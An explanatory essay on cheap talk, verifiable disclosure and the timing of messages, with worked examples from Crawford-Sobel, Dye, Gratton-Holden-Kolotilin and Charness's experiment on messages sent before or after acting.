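# Delayed disclosure, cheap talk and credibility: what a late message is worth and whether later actions restore belief in it

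## How a receiver weighs a message and its timing

Delayed disclosure is the release of information that the sender could have released sooner. Economists study it with sender-receiver games, models in which one party has private information and sends a message, and another reads the message and makes a decision that affects them both. The sender may be a company with an earnings forecast, a manufacturer with a test result or an AI developer with an evaluation of a new model. Most of the theory comes from two lines of work from the early 1980s. One concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be checked when they arrive. The other concerns hard evidence, which a sender can withhold but cannot fake. The two lead to nearly opposite predictions about silence.

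A firm knows whether its product is safe, and a buyer does not. The buyer decides how many units to order, and orders more when the product seems more likely to be safe. The firm is the sender and the buyer is the receiver. The firm's type is its private information, safe or unsafe, and a firm with a safe product is the good type. The bias is the gap between the decision the sender wants and the one the receiver would want with the same information. An unsafe firm wants a large order when an informed buyer would order nothing, so its bias is severe. An equilibrium consists of a rule for what each type of firm says, a rule for how the buyer responds, and the buyer's beliefs. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by deviating, and the buyer's beliefs follow from the firm's rule by Bayes' theorem.

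Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds. The odds of safety are the probability that the product is safe divided by the probability that it is not, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In the form that Milgrom used in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the receiver multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the product is safe divided by its probability if the product is unsafe. A buyer who sees a report arrive on some date, reads it and then watches what the firm does has three observations to use:

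odds after = odds before × timing ratio × words ratio × action ratio

The timing ratio compares how often safe and unsafe firms report on that date. Among firms that reported on that date, the words ratio compares how often safe and unsafe firms use those words. Among firms that reported on that date in those words, the action ratio compares how often each type takes that action. Without these conditions, the buyer would count the same clue twice.

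Suppose the buyer starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the product is safe. The report comes late, and unsafe firms are twice as likely as safe ones to report this late, so the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. In the report, the firm declares the product safe, which either type would do, so the odds don't change. The firm then offers an unconditional refund, which safe firms in this position do three times as often as unsafe ones, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. An action that is easier for a good sender to take than for a bad one is called a costly signal. Credibility here is how far a message moves a rational receiver's belief. Milgrom calls an observation neutral if it is equally likely from every type. Neutral news has a likelihood ratio of one and therefore no credibility, however well written it is.

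### What words alone can carry

In the example, the sentence "our product is safe" is neutral. Suppose that some statement brought the firm a larger order than any other. Both types want the larger order, the statement is free, and the buyer cannot check it, so both types would make it. The statement would then be equally likely from both, and the buyer would have no reason to order more. In equilibrium, every statement that firms actually make must therefore lead to the same order. Messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, an outcome game theorists call babbling.

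Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring game to show how much a message's credibility depends on the sender's incentives. An employer wants to give a demanding job to an able applicant and an undemanding job to a less able one, but only the applicant knows which she is. If the less able applicant would get a payoff of 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one, she has no reason to exaggerate, so the employer can believe what an applicant says about her ability. If the demanding job instead gives her 2 because it pays better, she claims high ability as readily as the able applicant does, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

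The altered game lacks what Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling. A statement is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true. They also call a statement of intent self-committing if the sender has an incentive to follow through once the receiver believes it. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to eat in company, meets both conditions. A promise of high effort in a prisoner's dilemma meets neither, because the sender does better with low effort whatever the other side believes.

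A message can also be self-committing without being self-signalling. Suppose two hunters each earn 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, while a hunter who hunts rabbits alone earns 8 and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. The statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by doing the same (9 against 8), but it is not self-signalling because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also prefers the other to hunt stag (8 against 7). Robert Aumann concluded that the statement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see merit in his argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

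The firm's statement "our product is safe" reports a fact, so only the self-signalling test applies, and the statement fails that test. "We will repair any unit that breaks" is a promise, and it is self-committing only if repairing units is more profitable for the firm than refusing once buyers have relied on the promise.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's words carry no information and the receiver ignores them. This is true even of the version of the hiring game in which nobody has a reason to lie, because an applicant whose words are ignored gains nothing by making them informative. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd among people who share a language. In their view, the receiver may disbelieve a message but should still understand it, so the serious obstacle to communication is incentives.

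The proof of babbling is limited in one way, because it relied on a single scale on which every type of firm prefers a larger order. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, reports a more general result of Lipnowski and Ravid for senders whose preferences do not depend on what they know. Every message such a sender uses must leave the sender equally well off, so messages can carry information when different decisions are equally good for the sender. In Wu's example, a job applicant has a degree that proves he is skilled but does not show whether in finance or in accounting, and he prefers a finance post whichever is true. The finance specialist always asks for finance, and the accountant asks for each post half the time. An employer who hears "finance" is then unsure enough to be willing to reject the applicant half the time. Asking for finance is therefore worth no more to the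 applicant than asking for accounting, which always brings an offer, and the employer learns something from unverifiable words. The buyer in the safety example has no two orders to offer that are equally good for the firm.

### Vague talk under partial conflict

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cheap talk between parties whose interests partly agree. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the version with round numbers, which replaces safe and unsafe with a grade ω that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The sender sees ω and sends a free message. The receiver then picks a number a and loses (a − ω)², so the receiver's best choice is ω. The sender loses (a − ω − b)² and would like the receiver to choose ω + b. Both know the bias b.

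Exact reports cannot be credible here, because the sender would add b to the number if the receiver took it at face value, and b + c if the receiver discounted it by c. Vague reports can be credible. Suppose b = 0.12 and the sender can say only "low" or "high", with the line between the two at x. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the lower interval, x/2, on "low" and the midpoint of the upper one, (1 + x)/2, on "high". A sender exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two words, or senders close by would switch. Its ideal choice, x + b, therefore lies halfway between the receiver's two choices, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.26. The receiver then chooses 0.13 on "low" and 0.63 on "high". A sender at 0.20 would like 0.32, which is nearer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it truthfully says "low" because "high" would raise the receiver's choice too far.

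The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, where b is the bias, and N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals therefore fit only if the bias is below 0.25. At 0.25 the dividing line between them reaches zero, and at that bias or any larger one the message conveys no information.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Dividing lines | Receiver's average squared error |
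|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact reports | none needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.0833 |

These are the most informative equilibria, but coarser ones also exist. The vagueness hurts the sender too. Its expected loss is the receiver's error plus b², or 0.0496 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.0144 if it could commit in advance to exact reports. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that partitions of this kind exist, but confirms the theorem with a sound proof.

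Senders often reveal more than the equilibrium allows, as laboratory studies have found in people. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight large language models in the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82% of the information in an exact report, compared with the 18% possible in equilibrium. The models mostly stated the true grade plus their own bias, which any receiver who notices the pattern can subtract. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that did exactly that, so vagueness would only have lowered the sender's payoff. The study therefore leaves open what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoff.

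### Hard evidence and the meaning of silence

When a sender can prove its claims, the predicted outcome changes from babbling to full disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say anything true about the contents or nothing at all, and the buyer can count the apples after the sale. The buyer can infer that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven, and that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport them. The salesman's best response to the buyer's "extreme skepticism", as Milgrom calls it, is to disclose everything.

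Economists call the process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, illustrates it with student grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the students just above that disclose too. The process stops only at 2.0. It requires that disclosure is free and that the receiver knows the sender has something to disclose.

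Milgrom saw that a seller might be able to hide how much data he has, and left the case unexplored. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the problem of managers who keep back information whose release would not harm the firm's earnings. In the model that bears on silence, the manager has no information with some probability p and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell an empty-handed manager from one with bad news, so managers with bad news can hide among the empty-handed. Disclosure then stops at a threshold T equal to the value that investors place on silence. In Smith's notation, with μ for the average before any news and F(T) for the share of cases below T,

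T = [pμ + (1 − p) F(T) E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)]

Under this formula, the threshold is about 2.62 if one student in five has no transcript to show, and about 2.83 if half have none. It never reaches the average of 3.0, because the silent group always includes some students who are hiding low grades. A cost of disclosure also stops unravelling, because senders whose news is only slightly better than what receivers would infer from silence gain too little by disclosing it.

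In the safe-or-unsafe example, suppose a firm of either type lacks proof with probability p. A safe firm keeps silent only when it has no proof, while an unsafe firm always keeps silent, so the likelihood ratio of silence, safe to unsafe, is p. If p is 0.2, silence turns even odds that the firm is safe into odds of 1 to 5. Silence proves a firm unsafe if every firm is known to have proof, and leaves the odds unchanged if no firm could have any. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that if investors learn bad news from elsewhere and managers then disclose information showing that matters are less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it.

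Silence is also harmless when every type prefers it. Farrell and Rabin describe an expert who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The employer will hire her as a well-paid manager if she keeps this to herself, or to do the right task at lower pay if she tells. She gains by staying silent whichever task is right, so her silence reveals nothing about it. Unravelling doesn't occur here because it requires a good type that gains by distinguishing itself from the others.

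Most real messages fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) treats these as the two ends of one scale, on which the cost of misreporting runs from zero for cheap talk to prohibitive for verifiable disclosure. Audits, the work of falsifying records and a dislike of lying all put a message between the ends. There, senders exaggerate and receivers allow for it. Lower types reveal themselves, while the highest types send the same few top messages and cannot be told apart. When the conflict of interest is large, cheap talk conveys nothing (babbling) and verifiable disclosure reveals everything (unravelling).

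### Where the date comes in

Apart from Jung and Kwon's remark about hindsight, none of these arguments has involved timing. Suppose the firm now chooses when to speak as well as what to say, and the buyer can still order on any of the dates. If waiting is free, the proof of babbling also applies to each combination of words and date. If saying "safe" in July brought a larger order than saying it in March, both types would say it in July, and the buyer would learn nothing from the date. Talk is therefore babbling on any date when every type wants the same response and the words cannot be checked.

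A wait that costs every type the same amount does not reliably make timing informative. One can construct an equilibrium in which a later message raises the receiver's belief that the firm is safe by just enough to offset the cost of waiting, but both types are then indifferent between the dates, so safe firms have no more incentive to wait than unsafe ones. For timing to be reliably informative, the types must differ in something behind the delay: whether they have proof, when they got it, what waiting costs them, or what they expect outsiders to find out in the meantime.

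People also use "delay" for three different intervals. Suppose the firm's laboratory finishes its tests in March, the firm ships the product in May, the buyer has to order by June, and the firm's report comes out in July.

Four months have passed since the firm learned the facts. To judge from this delay whether the firm was concealing them, the buyer needs some idea of when the laboratory finished. A firm whose tests ended in July would have published on the same day as this one with nothing to hide, so the doubt in Dye's model about whether the sender has evidence becomes doubt about how long the sender has had it. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) extend that model, in which messages are hard evidence, to several periods and several pieces of news. A manager deciding whether to release one piece must then allow for the chance of learning another.

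Two months have passed since the firm acted. In April it could have said "we will ship only if the tests are clean", a statement of intention that might have been self-committing. In July it can only say that the tests were clean when it shipped, and a claim about the past can be tested only for self-signalling. The time since acting can be long even when the time since learning is short. A firm that discovers a fault a year after shipping and reports it the next morning has concealed nothing, but its report comes too late to have committed it to any course of action at launch.

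The report comes a month after the buyer had to decide, which makes it less useful, however credible it is. Even conclusive proof in July cannot change an order placed in June, though it can still affect returns, claims for damages and the next order. If the firm had published at the end of May, it would still have withheld its results for over two months, but the buyer would have had them in time.

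## The case that delay is a sign of bad news

If a firm publishes a report at the end of May, a buyer who must order in June has time to read it but little time to check it. The strongest argument that delay is a sign of bad news starts from this lack of time to check. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models the argument and applies it mainly to political scandals that break shortly before an election.

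In a 2016 draft, Gratton and colleagues describe two such cases. On 8 September 2004, less than two months before a US presidential election, CBS broadcast a story about George W. Bush's military service based on four documents. Critics soon questioned the documents, and on 20 September CBS reported that its source had lied. The source could have avoided exposure before the vote by holding the documents until the last days of the campaign, but voters would then have had a reason to doubt them. In the other case, the sender waited. On 27 February 2012, six days before Russia's presidential election, state television reported a plot to kill Vladimir Putin, who was a candidate. The channel said it had received the information ten days earlier but did not explain the delay. Commentators questioned the timing and then the plot itself.

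The model concerns messages that fall between cheap talk and hard evidence, which the receiver checks gradually after release. For example, nobody could verify the Bush documents on the night of the broadcast, but anyone could examine them over the following weeks. An early release is more credible and leaves more time for scrutiny.

### The parts of the model and a two-date example

The sender is either good or bad and knows which. In the scandal case, the sender is the candidate's opponent, the receiver is the voter, and a good sender is one whose scandal is real. The receiver starts with some belief about how likely the sender is to be good, and the sender wants that belief to be as high as possible at a fixed deadline, such as election day. At a random date the sender gets the chance to release the material, and only the sender knows whether and when this happens. The sender can then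 release it at once, later or never. Release starts a flow of signals about the sender's type that lasts until the deadline, so an early release gives the receiver everything a later one would, and more.

In this model, the release itself is the message, so the sender has no choice of words. The receiver sees how close to the deadline the release comes, but not how long the sender held the information. Richard Holden, who helped create the model, applied this point in UNSW's *Vital Signs* (2020) to a New York Times report on Donald Trump's tax records, which appeared five weeks before an election. Only the newspaper knew when it could first have run the story. Holden still thought the date was a reason for confidence in the report, because it left time to prove the report wrong.

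A version with only two dates, early and late, illustrates the argument. There are 800 senders, half of them good. Half of each type can release early, and the rest get their material only late. Everyone must release by the late date. An early release is followed by a test, which bad senders fail half the time and good senders never fail. A late release leaves no time for a test. A sender who fails must be bad, so the receiver's belief that the sender is good drops to zero.

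The 200 good senders who can release early do so. The 200 bad senders with the same chance have to weigh the test against the suspicion that falls on latecomers:

- If none of them waited, belief in a late sender would stay at 0.5. Releasing early would bring a belief of 2/3 after a pass and zero after a failure, an average of 1/3, so they would do better to wait.
- If all of them waited, only good senders would release early, and the receiver would be certain of anyone who did. A bad sender who released early would then average 0.5, against 1/3 for a late release, so some would stop waiting.

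In equilibrium half of them wait. The early group then contains 200 good senders and 100 bad ones, which gives a belief of 2/3. The test exposes 50 of the bad ones, and belief in those who pass rises to 200 out of 250, or 0.8. The late group contains 200 good senders and 300 bad ones, which gives a belief of 0.4. A bad sender with an early chance is indifferent between the two dates, because

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4

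The receiver starts with odds of 1 to 1. An early release doubles them to 2 to 1, and a pass doubles them again to 4 to 1. A late release instead multiplies the starting odds by 2/3, which lowers them to 2 to 3.

Belief that the sender is good falls only to 0.4 because 200 of the 500 late senders are good. None of those 200 chose to be late, and neither did 200 of the 300 bad senders. Only the remaining 100 could have released earlier. A receiver who treated lateness as proof of a bad sender would be wrong about 40% of late senders.

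### Why scrutiny separates the types

In Lemma 1, Gratton and colleagues show that greater credibility, meaning a higher belief at the moment of release, raises the belief that both good and bad senders can expect at the deadline. If the belief at release is held fixed, an earlier release allows more scrutiny, which raises the belief a good sender can expect at the deadline and lowers the belief a bad sender can expect.

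In the example, the receiver believes after an early release that the sender is good with probability 2/3. The receiver cannot expect the test to raise or lower this belief on average, or the belief should have moved already. The sender knows more, so a good sender expects the test to take the belief to 0.8 on average, and a bad sender expects 0.4. Weighted by the receiver's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, these expectations average to 2/3.

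In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a general version of this for two people who start from different beliefs. Each expects new information to bring the other's belief closer to their own, and expects better information to bring it closer still. The theorem needs conditions on how beliefs and signals are ordered, but these always hold when there are only two possible types.

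The main result is that at any date when some bad senders release, every good sender who has the chance releases too. A bad sender is willing to release early and face more scrutiny only if early release brings enough extra credibility to make up for it. A good sender gains from both the credibility and the scrutiny, and so strictly prefers the early date.

The other step rules out two patterns. In the first, good and bad senders release on the same schedule. The receiver could then learn nothing about the sender from the date, so bad senders would wait in order to avoid scrutiny. In the second, only good senders release on some date. A release on that date would prove the sender good, so bad senders would release then too. The second argument assumes that scrutiny never proves that a sender is bad, so a receiver who is already certain that the sender is good stays certain.

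In the remaining mixture, bad senders release later than good ones in the likelihood-ratio order, meaning that the ratio of bad to good senders releasing on a date rises from each date to the next. This is a stronger statement than a difference in averages because it holds within any stretch of time. Even among messages released in the last month, for example, a receiver should trust those from the first week more than those from the last. Gratton and colleagues looked for this ordering in data on US presidential scandals and share offerings.

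### Choosing among equilibria

The ordering holds in every equilibrium, but the model has many equilibria. In another equilibrium of the two-date example, everyone releases late because the receiver would take an early release as proof that the sender is bad. The receiver's belief then stays at 0.5 throughout.

Gratton and colleagues rule out such cases with a standard refinement called divinity, which requires the receiver to attribute an unexpected move to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of receiver beliefs. Suppose that a sender in the all-late equilibrium releases early. A good sender would gain if the receiver then put the probability that the sender is good above 1/3, because passing the test would raise that probability above 1/2. A bad sender, who passes only half the time, could not gain even if the release made the receiver certain that the sender was good.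 The receiver should therefore conclude that the early sender is good, and good senders then no longer wait.

In the equilibrium that survives, good senders release as soon as they can. Bad senders are indifferent between releasing on any date and never releasing, and they spread their releases across the dates in the proportions that keep them indifferent. Early release works as a costly signal because it carries a risk of exposure that only bad senders run.

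The result still holds if senders are unsure of their own type and have only a favourable or unfavourable hint about it. The FBI director James Comey was in this position when he reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails eleven days before the 2016 election without knowing what it would find. If the hints vary in strength, more confident senders are willing to release from an earlier date. The result also holds if the deadline is uncertain. But it can fail if good senders strongly dislike risk or bad senders seek it. When the sender only needs to keep belief above a threshold and the prior is already above it, both types may prefer to release nothing.

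Bad senders may also be able to release sooner than good ones, for instance because a forger needs less time than an investigator. If all 400 bad senders in the example could release early, the number who wait would rise from 100 to 300, and every belief would stay the same.

In the opposite case, late messages are still bad news, but nobody delays on purpose. Suppose that only 40 of the 400 bad senders can release early. All 40 do, because early release now brings them an average belief of about 0.45, against 0.36 for late release. Gratton and colleagues accept that a bad sender may be late because it could not release early, so evidence that bad news comes late does not by itself show that anyone held it back.

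### How large the penalty for lateness is

Two quantities set the size of the penalty in the example. Let h be the share of each type that has no early chance, f the probability that a bad sender fails the test, and w the share of bad senders with an early chance who wait. With equal numbers of good and bad senders, the indifference condition is

(1 − f) / [1 + (1 − w)(1 − f)] = h / [2h + (1 − h)w]

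The left side is what a bad sender can expect from releasing early, and the right side is belief in a late sender. The solution is w = hf/(1 − f), or w = 1 (everyone) if that exceeds 1.

| No early chance (h) | Bad senders who fail (f) | Bad senders who wait (w) | Belief after early release | Belief after passing | Belief after late release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
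| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 20% | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 50% | two thirds or more | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

When honest senders are often late, as in the third row, a late message lowers belief only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48. The date matters mainly because it raises belief in the few who release early.

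However rare honest lateness becomes, belief in a late sender stays above 1/3 in this example, because bad senders can always risk the test instead of waiting. Suppose h is 10%. If half of the bad senders with an early chance still waited, belief in a late sender would fall to about 0.15. But bad senders would then average 0.4 by facing the test, so they switch to it until only a tenth of those with an early chance wait, and belief in a late sender recovers to 0.34.

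A stronger test makes a late message more suspicious, up to a point. With no test, f is zero, nobody has a reason to wait, and belief is 0.5 on both dates, as with pure cheap talk. As f rises, more bad senders wait and belief in late senders falls. Once f reaches two thirds, every bad sender waits and a stronger test changes nothing.

Kartik and colleagues find a similar effect when agents decide whether to pay for a public test of their ability or the quality of their product. Fewer agents take the test when it is more informative. This is because the weakest agent who takes it benefits from being grouped with stronger ones, and expects a more informative test to remove more of that benefit.

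The number of senders who fail is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a test. In the example, the test exposes 35 bad senders when it catches 20% of those who take it, 50 when it catches half, 30 when it catches 60%, and none when it catches two thirds or more. Even then, the test affects the outcome, because bad senders would release early without it.

### Late release compared with silence

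In the two-date example, every sender must release. In the full model, a sender can also stay silent, so the receiver has to compare a late message with no message at all. Gratton and colleagues solve a continuous-time version in which the chance to release arrives at a constant rate α. After a release, scrutiny exposes a bad sender at a constant rate λ but never exposes a good one. They illustrate it with a prior of 0.5, one unit of time before the deadline, α = 1 and λ = 2.

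If that unit is a year, about 63% of senders get the chance to release before the deadline. A bad sender who released on the first day would face an 86% risk of exposure, so bad senders do not release for the first five and a half months. An early release would make the receiver certain that they were good, but scrutiny would probably expose them before the deadline. This version can have dates on which only good senders release because scrutiny can prove that a sender is bad.

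After that, bad senders begin to release. The receiver's belief in a sender who releases at time t is

μ(t) = m / [1 − m(e^(λ(T − t)) − 1)]

where T is the deadline and m is the belief in a sender who never releases, here 0.34.

| Months elapsed | Belief if the sender releases now | Belief if the sender is still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

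A release after nine months is much worse news than a release after six. But it lifts the receiver's belief from 0.35 to 0.43, because a sender who is still silent is more suspect than one who has just spoken. Gratton and colleagues prove that a release raises belief at every date before the deadline. A late message is therefore bad news compared with an earlier message but good news compared with continued silence. A sender who has missed the early dates still gains credibility by releasing, although a bad sender expects scrutiny to reverse the gain.

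About 28% of bad senders release by the deadline, compared with 63% of good ones. Faster scrutiny widens the gap. If its rate, λ, doubles to 4, bad senders start to release only after about eight and a half months, and the share of them that releases by the deadline falls to about 16%. The receiver and good senders gain from faster scrutiny, while bad senders lose. The same is true when the chance to release comes sooner on average, but then more bad senders release, because silence looks worse.

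### Other kinds of message

Later messages can be less credible even when nobody can check them as they arrive. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, study an analyst who may make one prediction about a future event. The analyst is either an expert, who may learn the outcome at some random date, or a quack, who never learns it. The prediction is cheap talk when the analyst makes it, but the outcome later shows whether it was right. The analyst cares about reputation both before and after the outcome is known.

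In this model, the outcome becomes public on the same day no matter when the analyst speaks, so waiting does not reduce exposure. The penalty for lateness comes from the need to give experts a reason to speak promptly. A quack must be indifferent between guessing early and guessing late, or all quacks would choose the same date. Quacks and informed experts differ only in how likely they are to be right, so an informed expert will speak at once only if a correct early prediction earns at least as much reputation as a correct late one. Smirnov and Starkov show that, when experts report truthfully as soon as they learn the outcome and predictions come on more than one date, later predictions are less informative and earn less reputation.

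A silent analyst's reputation gradually improves, unlike in Gratton and colleagues' model, and any prediction lowers it until the outcome is known. Quacks accept that loss only if a top reputation is worth disproportionately more than a middling one, as it may be in a market with a few star analysts. If it isn't, all predictions come on a single date, so nothing can be inferred from their timing.

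With hard evidence, the result depends on whether the sender can prove when the evidence arrived. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) lets the facts change over time, so a product that was unsafe in March may be safe by the next spring. A sender obtains one piece of evidence at a random date. If the evidence carries a date the receiver can verify, then in the only equilibrium the sender discloses good evidence at once and bad evidence late or never. The sender holds bad evidence until it is so old that disclosing it hurts no more than staying silent. If the facts change about once a year in each direction, evidence takes two years on average to arrive, and the receiver starts at even odds, the paper's equations give a delay of about 14 months. If the bad state is permanent, old bad evidence is as damaging as new, and the sender never discloses it. Without verifiable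 dates, the sender may disclose good evidence late as well.

If senders could prove when they got their material, the two-date example would change even more. The 200 good and 200 bad senders who got theirs late could prove it, and the receiver's belief that a sender in that group was good would stay at its starting value of 0.5. Anyone who released late without such proof would be a bad sender who had waited, so the receiver's belief would be zero. Bad senders with an early chance would then do better to take the test, so none would wait.

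## The case that a message sent after the sender has acted is empty

A sender who can prove when it got its evidence escapes most of the suspicion that a late message attracts. Another objection, which applies however recently the sender learned the facts, is that cheap talk about the sender's own conduct is empty once the sender has acted. A firm might say in July that it tested its product before shipping it in May. The buyer did not see whether the firm ran the tests, and the firm can no longer change what it did. According to the objection, the firm would make the same claim either way, so the buyer learns nothing.

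### Aumann's argument and Farrell's reply

The argument comes from Aumann (1990), *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. His example uses the payoffs of the two hunters described earlier, where A is the safe choice (rabbits) and B is the risky one (stag). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
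| **Choose B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both players choose A and one in which both choose B. Both players prefer the second, but choosing B is risky. A player who thinks the other will choose B with probability p expects 9p from B and 7 + p from A, so B is better only if p is more than 7/8.

The players might therefore agree in advance to choose B. Aumann objects that each would make the agreement whatever he meant to do, because even a player who intends to choose A wants the other to choose B. Since every player would say "I will play B", the statement is not self-signalling and its likelihood ratio is one.

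Joseph Farrell answered the argument in 1988, before it appeared in print. In a passage that Charness (2000) quotes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Farrell finds the argument compelling if the player chooses his move before his message, but calls matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first.

The order of message and action might matter because of the payoffs. A player who has already chosen A can only gain by claiming B, since the claim may bring him 8 instead of 7. For a player who has not yet chosen, the claim is self-committing. But he has a reason to keep his word only if he expects the other player to believe him, and the other player should believe him only if he has that reason. Trust and distrust are both consistent, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur.

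### The Barcelona experiment

Charness tested both claims on 252 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Each session lasted ten periods. In each, Charness paired participants anonymously and at random within groups of six and drew one member of each pair to be the sender. The sender ticked A or B on a paper form, which went to the receiver.

The payoffs, in pesetas, were close to ten times Aumann's. Both players earned 70 if they both chose A and 90 if they both chose B. If their choices differed, the one who chose A earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Some participants sent the message first ("I intend to play…") and then chose. Others had to fill in their decision sheet before they received the message form ("I indicate that my play is…"), and their receivers knew this. A third group played without messages. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma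 in which the message came first and A was the better choice whatever the other player did.

| Order of play | Participants | Senders who announced B | Senders who played B after announcing it | Receivers who played B after that message | All choices that were B | Pairs in which both played B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, then act | 66 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| Act, then message | 36 | 82% | 57% | 56% | 47% | 38% |
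| No message | 84 | none | none | none | 35% | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 18 | 79% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 2% |

The remaining 48 participants played with payoffs taken from other experiments.

When the message came before the sender acted, Aumann's prediction was badly wrong. Senders nearly always announced B and nearly always kept their word, so receivers were right to trust them. The size of the risk made almost no difference. Both players chose B in 84%, 88% and 86% of pairs when the payoff to a lone B player was 50, 10 and 0 respectively.

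Students' respect for what they had written down cannot explain the 94%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where senders gained by breaking a promise to cooperate, most made that promise and about one in ten of those kept it.

The act-first sessions all used the version in which a lone B player earned 10. With those payoffs, a receiver does better by choosing B only if the probability that the sender chose B is above 6/7, or about 86%. Senders who announced B had chosen it 57% of the time. A receiver who relied on that average would have expected about 76 pesetas from A and 56 from B, and so should have ignored the announcement.

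But no group behaved like the average. The working paper behind the article, Charness (1998), *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reports the results for each group of six. Both players chose B in 0, 0, 4, 5, 29 and 30 of each group's 30 pairings. Individual receivers were also divided. Of the 36, 14 always answered an announcement of B with B, 13 always answered it with A, and eight of the other nine moved from B towards A during the session. Believing the messages was therefore sensible in the two groups where both players almost always chose B, but foolish in the two where that never happened.

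This spread makes it hard to say how much the order matters. Members of a group influence one another, so the cautious test treats each group as a single observation, which leaves only six for the act-first order. On that test, message-first play differs clearly from play without messages (p < 0.0001) and differs from act-first play at the 5% level. Act-first play does not differ detectably from play without messages. These two do differ (p < 0.01) if every choice is treated as independent, but that overstates the evidence. An intermediate test using only the third period gives p = 0.19 for individual choices of B and p = 0.06 for pairs in which both chose B.

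The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that a message is worth less after the act than before it, but much weaker evidence that a message after the act is worth nothing. With only six act-first groups, the experiment could have missed a difference between late messages and no messages. Both players chose B in at most 17 of the 30 pairings in each of the 14 groups without messages, but in 29 and 30 pairings in two of the act-first groups. That may be luck, or messages may have helped those two groups settle on B.

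### Whether the order changed the words or the deeds

Charness's tables show that, in the act-first sessions, 84 of the 85 senders who had chosen B announced B, as did 63 of the 95 who had chosen A. Senders who had chosen B were therefore about 1.5 times as likely to announce B as those who had chosen A (0.99 divided by 0.66). Aumann's argument implies that this likelihood ratio should be exactly one.

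In the message-first sessions, 296 of the 300 senders who chose B had announced B beforehand, as had 19 of the 30 who chose A. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.6, almost the same as in the act-first sessions, so the messages distinguished the two kinds of sender about equally well in both orders. But the share of senders who chose B was 91% (300 of 330) when the message came first and 47% (85 of 180) when the act came first.

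The second ratio is based on only 30 senders who chose A. It also measures something different from the first, because a message sent before the act can influence the act as well as describe it. Still, the comparison fits Farrell's reasoning. An early message had its effect largely by changing what the sender then did, which a late message cannot do.

The late announcement of B had some value because about a third of the senders who had chosen A admitted it instead of announcing B. Announcements of A were highly credible even after the act. Of the 33 act-first senders who announced A, 32 had chosen it, and all 33 receivers responded with A. Admitting to A cost the sender at most 10 pesetas, the difference between 80 and 70, and saved a trusting receiver 60.

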